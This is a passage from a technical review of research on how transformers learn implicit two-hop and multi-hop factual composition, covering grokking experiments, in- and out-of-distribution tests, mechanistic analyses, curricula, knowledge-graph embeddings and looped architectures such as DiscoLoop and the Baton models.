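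Wang and colleagues reversed this procedure. They first ran a question such as "Ana, mother, birthplace" and recorded every hidden state. They then swapped one token for another of the same kind, as in "Ana, boss, birthplace", choosing a swap that led to a different answer. Finally, they reran the original question and replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from the swapped question. The strength of the connection between that state and the answer is the share of 300 training composites in which the answer changed, from 0 to 1. Swapping a token instead of adding noise keeps the input within the kind of question the network was trained on.

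### The route from Ana to Lima

The analysis found that once a network has finished grokking, it answers in two stages, which meet at layer 5. The lower layers look up Ana's mother and store Bea in the hidden state for the token "mother". They barely change the hidden state for the token "birthplace", which still represents "birthplace" at layer 5 and stays the same when Ana or "mother" is changed in the question. The upper layers then combine Bea with "birthplace" to retrieve Lima.

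This is the two-copy algorithm, with one copy of Bea's birthplace in the lower layers and another in the upper ones.

Repeating the analysis at different points in training showed how the route had formed.

| Hidden state | When the training data are first fitted | After grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, token "mother" | Reads as Bea, but hardly affects the answer | Reads as Bea and strongly affects the answer |
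| Layer 5, token "birthplace" | Reads only weakly as "birthplace" | Reads clearly as "birthplace" |
| Layer 8, token "birthplace" | Reads as Lima | Reads as Lima |

The entry at the top left is the main evidence that stored composites come first. At that stage the network correctly produces "Lima", and Bea is present at layer 5, but replacing Bea with someone else there seldom changes the answer. The network must therefore reach "Lima" another way, most likely through a direct link from the three tokens "Ana, mother, birthplace". The low score on unseen composites is consistent with this, but it is still an inference because Wang and colleagues did not find the stored list itself among the parameters.

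*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which extended the experiment, explains why Bea is present even in a network that doesn't use her. The atomic question "Ana, mother" is identical to the beginning of the composite question, and the hidden state for "mother" cannot depend on what comes next, so it is the same in both. Training on the atomic fact therefore forces the network to produce Bea at that position, whether or not a second hop follows. In the paper's networks, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases during the memorising phase, when the networks could not yet compose.

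Ye and colleagues also used a stricter causal test. Wang and colleagues counted any change in the answer, so a replacement that merely disrupted the network would count too. Ye and colleagues took the hidden state for the bridge from one question, inserted it into another, and required the specific answer that the new bridge implies. For instance, if Finn's boss is Gia, inserting the state from "Finn, boss, sister" into "Ana, mother, birthplace" should make the network answer with Gia's birthplace. This almost never worked during memorisation. After the networks had generalised, it worked mainly in the middle layers, at the token for the first relation. This is strong evidence that the networks had learned to apply the second relation to the bridge, and not just to use the bridge as part of a pattern tied to one question.

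They also found that the networks' representation of each bridge changed. During memorisation, the hidden states for Bea as Ana's mother and Bea as Dan's aunt pointed in quite different directions. As ID accuracy rose, the states for the same person became more similar. This would let a network use one upper-layer copy of Bea's birthplace for every question that leads to her.

### Why the OOD test fails

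The two-copy algorithm also explains the score of zero on the OOD test. The upper layers learn a fact only if it came second in a training composite, because otherwise storing it there would not reduce the training loss. No OOD fact did, so the upper layers lack all of them.

Wang and colleagues found that the first half of the route still works on these questions. At layer 5 the hidden states contain the right bridge and the right second relation, as they do for ID questions, and the failure occurs after that layer.

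Their data split shows how specific the gap is. They assigned facts, not people, to the OOD set, so a typical entity has about 19 ID facts and one OOD fact. Suppose Bea's OOD fact is her birthplace. Training contains many composites that pass through Bea to her boss or her aunt, and many that end in someone else's birthplace. The network has therefore been trained to use Bea as a bridge and "birthplace" as a second relation. It still cannot combine the two, because the upper copy consists of individual facts and this one is missing.

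Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with a network of the same size and got the same failure whenever the second hop was an OOD fact. They also explain that training on the single fact "Bea, birthplace, Lima" teaches the upper layers little because the lower layers have already found Lima by layer 5, and the rest of the network only has to pass it on. To test this, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the final hidden state from the one at layer 5. It was almost exact for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to do a lookup themselves.

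They then tried to supply the missing copy. After normal training, they trained only the layers from layer 5 upwards on the OOD facts. These layers received the entity and the relation as hidden states rather than tokens, in the form in which a bridge would reach them. This extra training included no composites, yet accuracy rose substantially on the questions the networks had failed. The result is the most direct evidence that the upper copy was missing, because supplying it improved the networks' answers. Wang and colleagues' own version with shared layers, which needs no second copy, also learned to answer OOD questions, though slowly.

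### Comparing two people's ages

If the failure comes from doing one lookup after another, it should not occur in a task where both facts can be looked up at once. Wang and colleagues tested this with comparisons. They gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes each, such as age, and each attribute had 20 possible values. The network learned the values as atomic facts and had to answer whether one entity was younger than, older than, or the same age as another. As before, some atomic facts (here 10%) appeared in training only on their own.

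Generalisation again came long after the network had fitted the training data, but this time it extended to the OOD test, where the network had to compare two people's ages when neither age had been part of any comparison in training.

The internal analysis showed a different route, in which the lower layers look up both ages in parallel, each at the token for the person concerned, and the upper layers compare them. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so one copy of the facts in the lower layers is enough. The model stores OOD ages in the same place as other ages and retrieves them in the same way.

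The upper layers also have less to learn for comparison than for composition. With 20 possible values, there are only 400 ordered pairs to compare, and training on the ID facts covers them thoroughly. A new person's age is a value that the upper layers have already handled many times. In the composition task, the upper layers need a separate fact for each combination of bridge and relation. The contrast between the tasks therefore supports the storage explanation, but the tasks differ in more than the order of the lookups.

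A harder version of the task withheld some people's ages from training entirely. The training data compared these people only with people whose ages were given, and the test compared two people whose ages were both withheld. Answering required finding suitable intermediaries among hundreds of facts. After long training, the network got 99.3% right, against 33.3% for guessing. It could also state most of the withheld ages when asked directly. These ages could be inferred from the comparisons. For example, if Ana is older than everyone aged 40 and younger than everyone aged 42, she must be 41. The network had in effect inferred atomic facts from the facts that depend on them, which is the reverse of composition, and stored them.

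### Late generalisation without a bridge

A late rise in test accuracy does not by itself show that a network has begun to chain facts. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used transformers that share parameters between layers and a graph of the same size. When they added training composites in which every OOD fact came second, the accuracy curve looked like ordinary grokking. But the logit lens did not show the correct bridge in the middle layers on the way to the answer. This is weak evidence alone, but a further test strengthens it. When taught 2,000 new atomic facts, the networks memorised them but could not combine them with old ones.

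Networks that showed the bridge entity could combine a new fact with an old one if the new fact came first. If it came second, they still found the bridge entity but failed to combine the facts. A network may thus have a working mechanism for composition without being able to use it for every fact it has learned.

He and colleagues also question whether such long training is necessary. When they gave networks enough composites to cover each OOD fact in both positions, the networks were answering through the bridge within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million on the original data. On this view, grokking happens as the network slowly adds sparsely practised facts to a route it established early on. That agrees with the effect of φ in Wang and colleagues' runs, though He and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to ordinary transformers without shared layers.

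### How far the setting is from real language models

Other groups besides Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have repeated the main results. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found OOD accuracy near zero on a smaller graph of 200 entities when they kept the original form of the training data. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) reports the same division at layer 5. Most of these studies use the same kind of random graph and a network of the same size, so their agreement is better evidence that the results are reproducible than that they are general.

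In a random graph, every atomic fact is equally important and no shortcut exists, whereas real text repeats some facts thousands of times and others once, and contains many shortcuts. Wang and colleagues accept this difference because it lets them know exactly what each network was trained on. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) reports that late generalisation can also occur on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions with real-world content, if the experimenters adjust the mixture of facts in training.

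Real names usually take up several tokens, and different people share them. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this by giving each entity a first and last name, with up to 40 entities sharing each one. Networks generalised later when more entities shared a name, but they always generalised on the ID test and never on the OOD test. The hidden state at layer 5 gradually came to include the bridge's last name as well, so the network had more to learn before it could chain facts.

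The loss is a more serious difference. Wang and colleagues trained their networks only on the final answer, whereas a language model has to predict every token in its training text. After "Ana's mother's", a language model learns to guess among "birthplace", "boss" and many other possible next words, at about the point where it would otherwise be working out that Ana's mother is Bea.

Zhang and Chen compared the two kinds of training on the same facts. Their ordinary eight-layer transformer got at most 1.2% correct on the OOD test under both. It scored under 32% on the ID test, but training contained only two composites per atomic fact, so this is weak evidence of how it would do at the ratios Wang and colleagues used. The clearest effect was in one of Zhang and Chen's looped designs, which identifies the bridge at the point where the next word is the second relation. Trained on every token,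 it scored 2 to 4% on the ID test. When they stopped training it to predict the second relation in two-hop sentences, and changed nothing else, its score rose to between 99 and 100%.

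## Which facts must be seen in compositions during training

Wang and colleagues varied how many composites a network trained on. Later studies still use an ordinary transformer, but vary which facts appear in the composites, in which position, and in what order the network trains on them.

### First hop and second hop

Ye and colleagues split Wang and colleagues' OOD test by position, making the first fact, the second or both OOD, and Zhang and colleagues later repeated the split. Both groups kept Wang and colleagues' kind of graph and mixture of training data, in which every composite chains two ID facts. For the question of where Ana's mother was born, the results were:

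| "Ana's mother is Bea" | "Bea was born in Lima" | Accuracy on unseen composites |
|---|---|---|
| ID | ID | Near perfect after long training |
| OOD | ID | Rises much later, to over 80% in Zhang and colleagues' run |
| ID | OOD | Near zero |
| OOD | OOD | Near zero |

A network can therefore use a fact that never appeared in a composite during training, as long as that fact comes first. Zhang and colleagues trained their network for 3.5 million steps (263 hours) to get this result.

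The first hop has an advantage because training on the atomic fact alone already puts a representation of Bea in the right place for the second hop. The upper layers then have to recognise that representation. Ye and colleagues found that representations of Bea from OOD facts gradually grew more similar to those from ID facts, and that accuracy on questions with an OOD first hop rose at the same time.

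The networks learned to use OOD first hops with 80% ID facts, but not with 50% or 30%. They also failed when Ye and colleagues removed the ID atomic facts and kept the composites. Ye and colleagues call the success illusory, because it depends on the networks having already practised using Bea as a bridge for other people. Still, the networks could not have stored their correct answers, since no training composite used the fact about Ana's mother.

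### What a second hop needs

To find out what makes a fact usable as a second hop, Ye and colleagues chose some ID facts and removed every training composite in which those facts came second. If "Bea's boss is Carl" was one of them, the network still saw it on its own and as a first hop, as in "Bea's boss's sister". The network consistently failed on questions such as "Ana's mother's boss", where the fact comes second, while its accuracy on other questions did not change. Among the facts that did come second in training, the network learned to use the more frequent ones sooner.

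Atomic facts mattered less than this kind of practice. A network trained only on composites still learned to answer new ones, though later than a network that also saw the atomic facts. In another run, Ye and colleagues left out some atomic facts but kept composites built from them, and the network could state the missing facts when asked. When they left out all the ID atomic facts and kept the OOD ones, the network could state some of the missing facts early on but later lost this ability, while its accuracy on composites kept rising. A network can therefore use an intermediate entity to answer a composite without being able to name that entity when asked for the atomic fact.

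Three-hop questions show the same pattern. Each of the three facts can be ID or OOD, which gives eight combinations. Only two succeeded: three ID facts, and an OOD fact followed by two ID facts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the upper layers, which learn from atomic facts only to pass on an answer. To test this further, they blocked the connections between tokens in layers 6 to 8. Accuracy barely changed when they stopped "birthplace" from receiving information from "Bea" in an atomic question, but it fell almost to zero when they stopped the second relation from receiving information from the first in a two-hop question. As a remedy, they made the upper four layers share parameters with the lower four, which raised accuracy to 97% when only the second hop was OOD and to 84% when both were.

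Real collections of facts may offer much less practice in composition than these graphs. Zhang and colleagues cite a φ of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. *Grokking in the Wild* reports late generalisation only after facts were added to raise φ to 6.25. That paper calls new combinations of familiar parts "out-of-distribution", so its result corresponds to success on the ID test here.

### Invented biographies

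The random graphs represent each person by a single token. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* studies the same question in English sentences. The researchers invented 100,000 people and gave each one six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and kept each person's friend and enemy within that person's own group.

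All the networks trained on biographies of everyone, each written in five wordings. The training text could also include composites involving one group, the exposed people. People in the held-out group never appeared in a composite, whether as the starting person, the bridge or the answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group.

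When training contained only the biographies, a network correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions about held-out people and about 1% of two-hop questions. Networks up to six times larger did no better on the two-hop questions.

Of the designs discussed here, this condition comes closest to teaching base relations first and their compositions afterwards. The researchers tried to add the compositions by fine-tuning on two-hop questions. Training only a small set of added parameters brought accuracy on the exposed group to 8%. Training all the parameters brought it to 99%, but the network could then answer only 1% of one-hop questions about held-out people. The exposed group included the people in the fine-tuning questions, so memorised answers could account for the 99%.

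They next tried nine ways of adding text about the exposed people before fine-tuning. Some used sentences and others used records, which list a person, a relation and a value. Composites either omitted the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", or named it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Text added for exposed people | Two-hop, exposed people | Two-hop, held-out people | One-hop, held-out people |
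|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| Atomic facts as records | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| Sentences, bridge omitted | 54 | 1 | 75 |
| Sentences, bridge named | 2 | 2 | 89 |
| Records, bridge omitted | 71 | 1 | 40 |
| Records, bridge named | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| Records of both kinds | 69 | 1 | 48 |
| Sentences of both kinds | 68 | 1 | 79 |
| Sentences and records of both kinds | 76 | 1 | 82 |
| All of the above | 71 | 1 | 80 |

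No format helped with the held-out people, and a Llama-style network of the same size gave the same pattern. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% everywhere, even for exposed people. Adding composites also weakened recall of the biographies, probably because they made up 70% of the training mixture, leaving less room for atomic facts.

The scores for exposed people are weaker evidence of chaining than they appear to be. Fine-tuning left out questions about the test people, but the earlier training text included composites about them. A network that had stored "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" would answer correctly without chaining. The two versions of the text fit this reading, since only the sentences that omit the bridge state the composite fact by itself.

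Another analysis supports the same conclusion. With the best mixture, the network correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions when it got both underlying facts right, compared with 76% overall. A network that chained its own atomic facts should do better when it knows both. The researchers suggest that the added text teaches associations about particular people rather than a reusable rule.

Leaving out the middle person also helped in Detkov and Thomson's family experiment, but there the models answered questions about relationships that were missing from the training text. Omitting this bridge can therefore encourage a general rule in some settings, though there is little sign of one in the biographies.

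### Practising the second position without composites

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition* concludes that exposure to composites during pretraining is a necessary condition for latent composition. Venuto and Venuto have a counterexample, on a graph of 200 entities and 20 relations. They kept all the usual training data, including composites of ID facts, and added a second version of every atomic fact with a meaningless placeholder in front:

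Usual form: Bea, birthplace → Lima
Added form: placeholder, Bea, birthplace → Lima
Two-hop question: Ana, mother, birthplace → Lima

In the added form, "birthplace" is in the third position, as it is in the two-hop question, and Bea is in the position where the network would normally work out the bridge. The new examples contain no composites. OOD accuracy had stayed near zero on the usual data. With the new examples, it rose after a delay until the network answered all the OOD questions correctly.

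They then removed parts of the added data to see which parts mattered. When only OOD facts appeared in the new form, OOD accuracy did not rise, so seeing a fact in the right position is not enough. When all the ID facts but only some of the OOD facts appeared in the new form, the network generalised partially. When they removed the ID composites, the network failed on both ID and OOD questions.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that ID facts link the new form to the composites. The network learns from composites to use "Bea, boss" as a second hop, and it learns that the new form means the same thing. It can then process OOD facts in the new form by the same route. This hypothesis would explain why the ID facts were needed in both forms.

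The result is less complete on Wang and colleagues' full graph of 2,000 entities, where OOD accuracy began to rise much later and had not reached 100% when training ended. When only some of the OOD facts were in the new form, OOD accuracy did not rise at all. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would close the gap, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

In a related intervention, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper four layers extra training after each pass through the data, feeding the embeddings of atomic facts directly into layer 5. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second hop was OOD, but fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first hop was OOD. It was about 4% when both were. The upper layers had learned the missing facts, but the extra training disrupted their use of bridges that came from OOD first hops.

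### Right answers with no composites at all

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, went further and removed composites from training. They added "identity bridge" examples, in which the network reads a bridge entity and has to repeat it, such as "Bea → Bea". Without these examples, nothing in training requires the network to treat Bea as an answer and Bea in a question as the same entity. Ordinary transformers trained on them reached almost 100% accuracy on two-hop questions in the simplest setting, which had one first relation and one second relation.

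To explain this, Lin and colleagues studied a one-layer model in which each token has a fixed score for every possible answer, and the model adds up the scores of the tokens in the question. Training on "Bea → Bea" and "Bea, birthplace → Lima" makes the token "Bea" give high scores to both Bea and Lima. The token "Ana" must also give Bea a high score, because Bea is Ana's mother. Training tends towards the solution with the least independent structure, so "Ana" takes on the same pattern of scores as "Bea" and gives Lima a high score too. The relations then only determine whether the answer is a bridge or a final answer.

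Such a model links Ana directly to Lima without looking up her mother, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. This shortcut also explains why accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of first relations from one to nine. If Ana has nine relatives with nine different birthplaces, her token raises the scores of all nine places, and adding the score for "mother" cannot pick out the right one.

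*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that identity examples are both sufficient and necessary for two-hop answers in a simplified setting with no composites in training. Venuto and Venuto also trained with identity examples and no composites, but accuracy stayed at zero on their graph, where 20 relations can occur in either position. The two graphs differ in other ways, so this result does not refute Lin and colleagues, but it suggests that the effect is limited to very simple sets of relations.

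### Longer chains

The studies so far test what happens when a fact has never appeared in the right position. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, instead study networks trained on every fact in every position they need. They trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on profiles of 500 invented people with 20 relations, and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The people are arranged in five levels, and each person's relations lead to people in the level above. All questions start from the 100 people at the bottom. The test questions were new combinations of facts that appeared in training questions, as in an ID test.

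| Hops | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest training set that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | None tried | 20,000 (99.9% correct) |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 (4.9%) | 200,000 (94.6%) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 (6.3%) | 2,000,000 (100%) |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by ten, which Yao and colleagues describe as exponential growth. With 250 people and 10 relations, the network needed 5 times as many questions for three hops as for two, and 20 times as many for four hops as for two. Larger versions of GPT-2, and a version already trained on ordinary text, showed the same kind of growth.

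Lack of practice with individual facts cannot explain the failures. Only 2,000 atomic facts can come last in a three-hop question, so the 100,000 questions in the failed training set used each of them about 50 times. The network had seen too few combinations of facts. Yao and colleagues tested this by allowing only one relation at each of the first two hops in four-hop questions. The network then learned the task from 20,000 questions, and the number it needed grew rapidly as they allowed more relations, although the chains were still four facts long.

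The thresholds may depend on how long the networks trained. Yao and colleagues stopped training after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for the largest four-hop task, but Wang and colleagues' main network began to generalise long after it had fitted its training data. Some of the networks that failed might have succeeded with more training.

### Why longer chains need more layers

Yao and colleagues found that the networks looked up one person after another in successive layers. In the four-hop network, replacing information about the first bridge changed the answer mainly when done in layer 1, and replacing information about the second did so mainly in layers 2 and 3. They then trained shallower networks on the smaller dataset. Three-layer networks scored 96% on two-hop questions but only 55% on three-hop ones, which took four layers to solve. On four-hop questions, four-layer networks scored 83%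 and five-layer networks scored 95%.

They also prove that the number of layers must eventually grow with the number of hops. In their questions, the relations come before the name, so a transformer processes "the teacher of the instructor of" before it receives the name. The last few tokens must then get the information they need about the relations through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. With L layers, H attention heads per layer, and d numbers of p bits each per head, the final four tokens can receive at most 4LpdH bits.

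For some sets of relations, the number of different results that k relations in a row can produce grows exponentially with k. Telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH must be at least k/2, which gives

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof assumes that the name does not affect which tokens the network attends to. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable but could not prove the result without it.

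The bound is very loose for networks of this size. GPT-2 small has d = 768 and H = 12, so with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million, and the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The bound shows that depth and width cannot both stay fixed as chains grow without limit, but the evidence that four hops need about four or five layers comes from the experiments.

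### Ordering the data from easy to hard

Yao and colleagues also tested whether shorter questions help with longer ones. In mixed training, the network saw two-, three- and four-hop questions together. In curriculum training, it started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions in later stages. Both methods used the same total number of steps. The table shows the smallest number of questions of the target length with which the network got more than 80% right.

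| Training | Three-hop questions needed | Four-hop questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Target questions only | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Shorter questions mixed in | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Shorter questions first | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The curriculum for four hops also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, bringing the total to 232,000. This is about a ninth of what the network needed without the shorter questions. Since mixed training used the same shorter questions, the benefit on this dataset came from the order in which the network saw the questions. On the smaller dataset, mixing alone halved the number of four-hop questions needed.

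Checks during training suggest why order matters. When the network trained only on four-hop questions, the lookups for the first three people appeared at about the same time, around step 17,000. With the curriculum, the first lookup appeared in the first stage and later stages added more in deeper layers, so the network could build on a working two-hop solution instead of finding the whole chain at once.

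Learning atomic facts first may not be enough. The curriculum's first stage already contained compositions, so it tested the effect of learning short compositions before long ones. In the biography experiment, where the network learned only atomic facts before any compositions, fine-tuning either barely worked or destroyed other knowledge. The two studies differ in their data and training methods, but together they suggest that a model benefits from practising composition early in training.

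### Where the designs agree and conflict

In all the studies, learning an atomic fact on its own does not enable an ordinary transformer to use it as a second hop. This holds for single-token names and for English sentences, and, in Zhang and Chen's comparison, whether training covers only the final answer or every token.

The studies disagree about whether the missing practice has to come from composites. The biography study claims it does, but none of its formats gave held-out people any practice in the second position. Venuto and Venuto supplied that practice with atomic facts, and Zhang and colleagues supplied it by training the upper layers separately. In both cases the networks also trained on many composites of other facts. The more defensible claim is that a network needs composites to learn the procedure, and must practise each fact in a form the procedure can use.

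The evidence on first hops also conflicts. Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that networks can eventually use OOD facts as the first hop, whereas Johnston and colleagues' networks failed with OOD facts in either hop. Longer training may explain the difference. The proportion of facts held out may also explain it, since Ye and colleagues' networks failed too when half of the facts were OOD. The biography study doesn't resolve the conflict because its training composites included nothing about the held-out people, so both hops were unfamiliar.

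## Models built or trained to reuse stored relations

Ordinary transformers seem to fail the OOD test because their second hop cannot access the first hop's store of facts. If that explanation is complete, a model whose two hops share one store should be able to use any atomic fact in either position, even one that never appeared in a composite during training. Researchers have built several such models. Some pass the test, and the failures show what else composition requires.

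### Relations as operations on vectors

Knowledge-graph embeddings, which predate transformers, have a shared store by design. A knowledge graph is a collection of atomic facts. An embedding model represents each entity in it as a vector (a list of numbers) and each relation as an operation that turns one vector into another. In a model called TransE the operation is addition, so training tries to make Ana's vector plus the "mother" vector land on Bea's vector. A composite relation needs no storage of its own, because the model can compute it as a sum:

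x(Ana) + w(mother) + w(birthplace) ≈ x(Lima)

TransE uses the same vector w(birthplace) whether birthplace comes first or second. But the order of addition doesn't matter, so TransE gives the same answer for Ana's mother's boss and Ana's boss's mother. The bilinear model represents each relation as a matrix, and the product of two matrices can depend on their order.

Guu, Miller and Liang (2015), in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, trained such models on single facts and then tested them on chains of facts. Some test questions combined only facts from the training set, in chains that were absent from training. The score was the average share of wrong candidates ranked below the right answer, so guessing gives 50%. On facts from Freebase, a large public database, the bilinear model scored 49.3% and TransE 85.3%.

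The models failed even though they had the right facts in a store that both hops could use. Guu and colleagues attribute the failure to errors that build up along the chain. Training on single facts stops once Bea's vector is closer to x(Ana) + w(mother) than any wrong answer's vector by a fixed margin. The remaining distance does no harm in a one-hop question, but in a two-hop question the second operation starts from a point that is slightly off and adds its own error. Penalising this distance did not help at any strength they tried.

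After the models had learned the single facts, Guu and colleagues trained them on chains sampled by random walks through the graph. This raised the bilinear model's score on unseen Freebase chains to 82.1% and TransE's to 87.5%. It also reduced error in predicting missing single facts by up to 43%. One reason may be that some chains imply a single named relation. For instance, the place where someone's parents live is often that person's birthplace. Chain training moved the matrix for "nationality" closer to the product of matrices for two-step paths that predicted nationality well, and hardly moved it towards the products for irrelevant paths.

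### A shared memory that still fails

*Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (Kumar, 2026) describes a model that removes the build-up of error between hops but still fails at composition. The model adds all 272,115 training facts of a standard test graph into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. To store "Ana's mother is Bea", it combines the vectors for "Ana", "mother" and "Bea" by circular convolution, an operation it can approximately undo. Undoing the combination with "Ana" and "mother" gives a noisy version of Bea's vector, which a cleanup step replaces with the exact vector of the closest known entity. For a two-hop question, the model uses Bea's exact vector to query the same memory again.

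On 69,855 two-hop questions whose relation pairs had never appeared as composites, the model's accuracy was 0.017%, compared with 0.007% for guessing. Kumar reports that the first hop works well, because the top-ranked entity was a valid bridge for 84.5% of the distinct combinations of first entity and first relation. But the combinations that failed account for most of the questions, so the model had a valid bridge for only about 23% of the questions. It answered 0.03% of the questions with a valid bridge correctly.

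Kumar then asked for the second-hop facts on their own. The model got 7.0% of them right, compared with 26.7% of ordinary facts. The proposed explanation is that entities and relations in many chains also appear in many stored facts, which interfere with one another when the model adds them together. This is plausible but incomplete, because a second hop that works 7% of the time should give far more than 0.03% correct answers. Part of the gap probably arises because relations in this graph can have many answers, so a valid bridge may not lead to the expected answer. Kumar also did not vary the size of the memory, a change that would have tested the interference explanation directly.

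### Running the same layers twice

Looped transformers use the architecture behind language models but run the same layers more than once, so each loop can use the same stored relations. The first loop can find Bea, and the second can look up her birthplace. The shared-layer network of Wang and colleagues worked this way, with the same parameters in its lower and upper four layers, and it slowly learned to answer OOD questions. Its training data had a φ of 12.6.

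Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, used a graph of the same size with φ = 7.2, the ratio in Wang and colleagues' main run. Their network ran its four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one loop, it never learned to answer OOD questions. With two, it learned after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four, after about 2,000. Training with four loops also took less wall-clock time than with two, although each step required more computation. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, stayed at zero OOD accuracy throughout training.

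The looped networks first memorised the training data, then learned to answer ID questions, and learned to answer OOD questions only once ID accuracy was nearly perfect. At first they answered training questions correctly without a bridge that was readable through the logit lens. The bridge became readable as they began to generalise.

In the ordinary eight-layer network, Kohli and colleagues could read the bridge of an OOD question only at layer 7 or later, compared with about layer 5 for ID questions. Wang and colleagues had found the right bridge at layer 5 in both cases. If Kohli and colleagues are right, the missing second copy is not the only obstacle, because the first hop also finishes too late in an ordinary network.

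Looping also helped with longer chains. In a smaller graph of 200 entities and 10 relations, Kohli and colleagues started with two-hop questions and added the next length whenever accuracy reached 95%, with 15,000 training questions of each length. A network trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops, and with more loops at test time it could answer questions of up to 24 hops. A network trained with a varying number of loops took over 1.3 million steps to master four hops, but very few more to reach 19. Running too many loops made the answers worse, an effect known as overthinking.

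In an earlier version of this experiment, the networks used a shortcut that made them seem to succeed at 80 hops. The last few relations in a long chain almost determined the answer, so the networks could ignore where the chain began. Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making every relation one-to-one, so that no two starting entities led to the same answer through the same chain.

The networks' starting parameters mattered too. In the main experiments, Kohli and colleagues set some parameters to zero so that each loop initially passed its input on unchanged. With the usual random start, one of five runs of the same five-loop design gained nothing from extra loops, one gained steadily, and three gained to varying degrees but deteriorated when the loops continued.

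A shared store does not always make new facts usable immediately. The networks of He and colleagues also shared parameters between layers, but they could not use newly taught facts as second hops. He and colleagues conclude that the networks needed either another long period of grokking or many more composites that included the new facts. The second loop had access to each new fact, so a lack of access cannot fully explain the failure.

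### The form in which the bridge arrives

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining problem to how the bridge entity is represented. In an atomic question about Bea, the network receives the embedding of her name, but in a two-hop question the second loop receives a hidden state instead. The output layer may be able to decode that state as "Bea" even though it differs from the inputs that the lookup learned to handle.

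They tested this on two graphs, A and B, with no entities in common. Each graph has 500 entities with 10 relations per entity, and both graphs draw on the same 50 relations. This gives 5,000 atomic facts per graph. Training included all the atomic facts from both graphs and 10,000 composites from graph A, so φ is 2 for that graph. The OOD questions came from graph B. This is a harder test than Wang and colleagues' version, because no entity in graph B served as a bridge in training.

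A plain looped transformer correctly answered all the training questions, 71.1% of the ID questions and 8.3% of the OOD questions. Its predictions after the first loop gave the correct bridge a probability of essentially 1 on both tests. The cosine similarity between the hidden state and the bridge's embedding was 0.33 for ID questions and 0.27 for OOD questions, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated.

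Fu and colleagues then changed the hidden state between the loops of the trained network, with no further training:

new state = (1 − α) × hidden state + α × embedding of the predicted bridge

With α = 0.1, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about α = 0.5, both ID and OOD accuracy approached 100%. The network had therefore already found the bridge and stored the facts where the second loop could reach them. It had failed because the bridge reached the lookup in an unfamiliar form.

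Their new design, DiscoLoop, makes this correction part of the network. After the first loop, at every token, it adds a weighted average of embeddings to the hidden state:

new state = hidden state + α × norm(Σ pᵥ Wᵥ)

Here Wᵥ is the embedding of word v, pᵥ is the probability the network gives that word, and "norm" rescales the result. If the network is certain of Bea, the sum is her embedding. Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on both tests, with accuracy rising sharply after about 500 passes through the data. DiscoLoop reached about 95% on the OOD test with English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie". It reached about 65% on three-hop OOD questions, while the plain loop stayed near zero.

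Lin and colleagues address the same mismatch by including identity examples in the training data, and chain of thought avoids it by writing the bridge in the text. DiscoLoop is meant to give the benefit of chain of thought without generating that text.

### The Baton models

Zhang and Chen repeated the two-graph test in November 2026 and got a different result. They used the same numbers of entities, relations and training facts, but wrote the facts as sentences, such as "Ana 's mother 's birthplace is Lima". They trained each model in two ways. Answer-only training corrects just the model's prediction of "Lima". Every-token training also corrects its prediction of each next word in the sentence, which is how language models learn.

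The three baselines were a plain loop of four layers run twice, an ordinary eight-layer transformer, and DiscoLoop. None exceeded 1.2% on the OOD test at any point in any run, under either kind of training.

Their own designs, the Baton models, are looped transformers that pass the bridge entity to the second loop in a separate slot. Each token has one slot, which holds the token's own embedding during the first loop. Between the loops, the model replaces this embedding with that of the entity it has worked out at that token. In the second loop, a token can read the slots of earlier tokens but not its own.

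The three variants differ in where the slot's new content comes from. Baton-H uses the model's ordinary prediction at that token. Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ take it from an extra set of hidden states, which start from the embedding of "is", the word before the answer in every sentence. No training target applies directly to these extra states, so they can represent Bea while the ordinary states predict the next word. Baton-Q also places the bridge one token earlier than Baton-Q₀, so that the bridge is as far from the following words as it would be in an atomic sentence.

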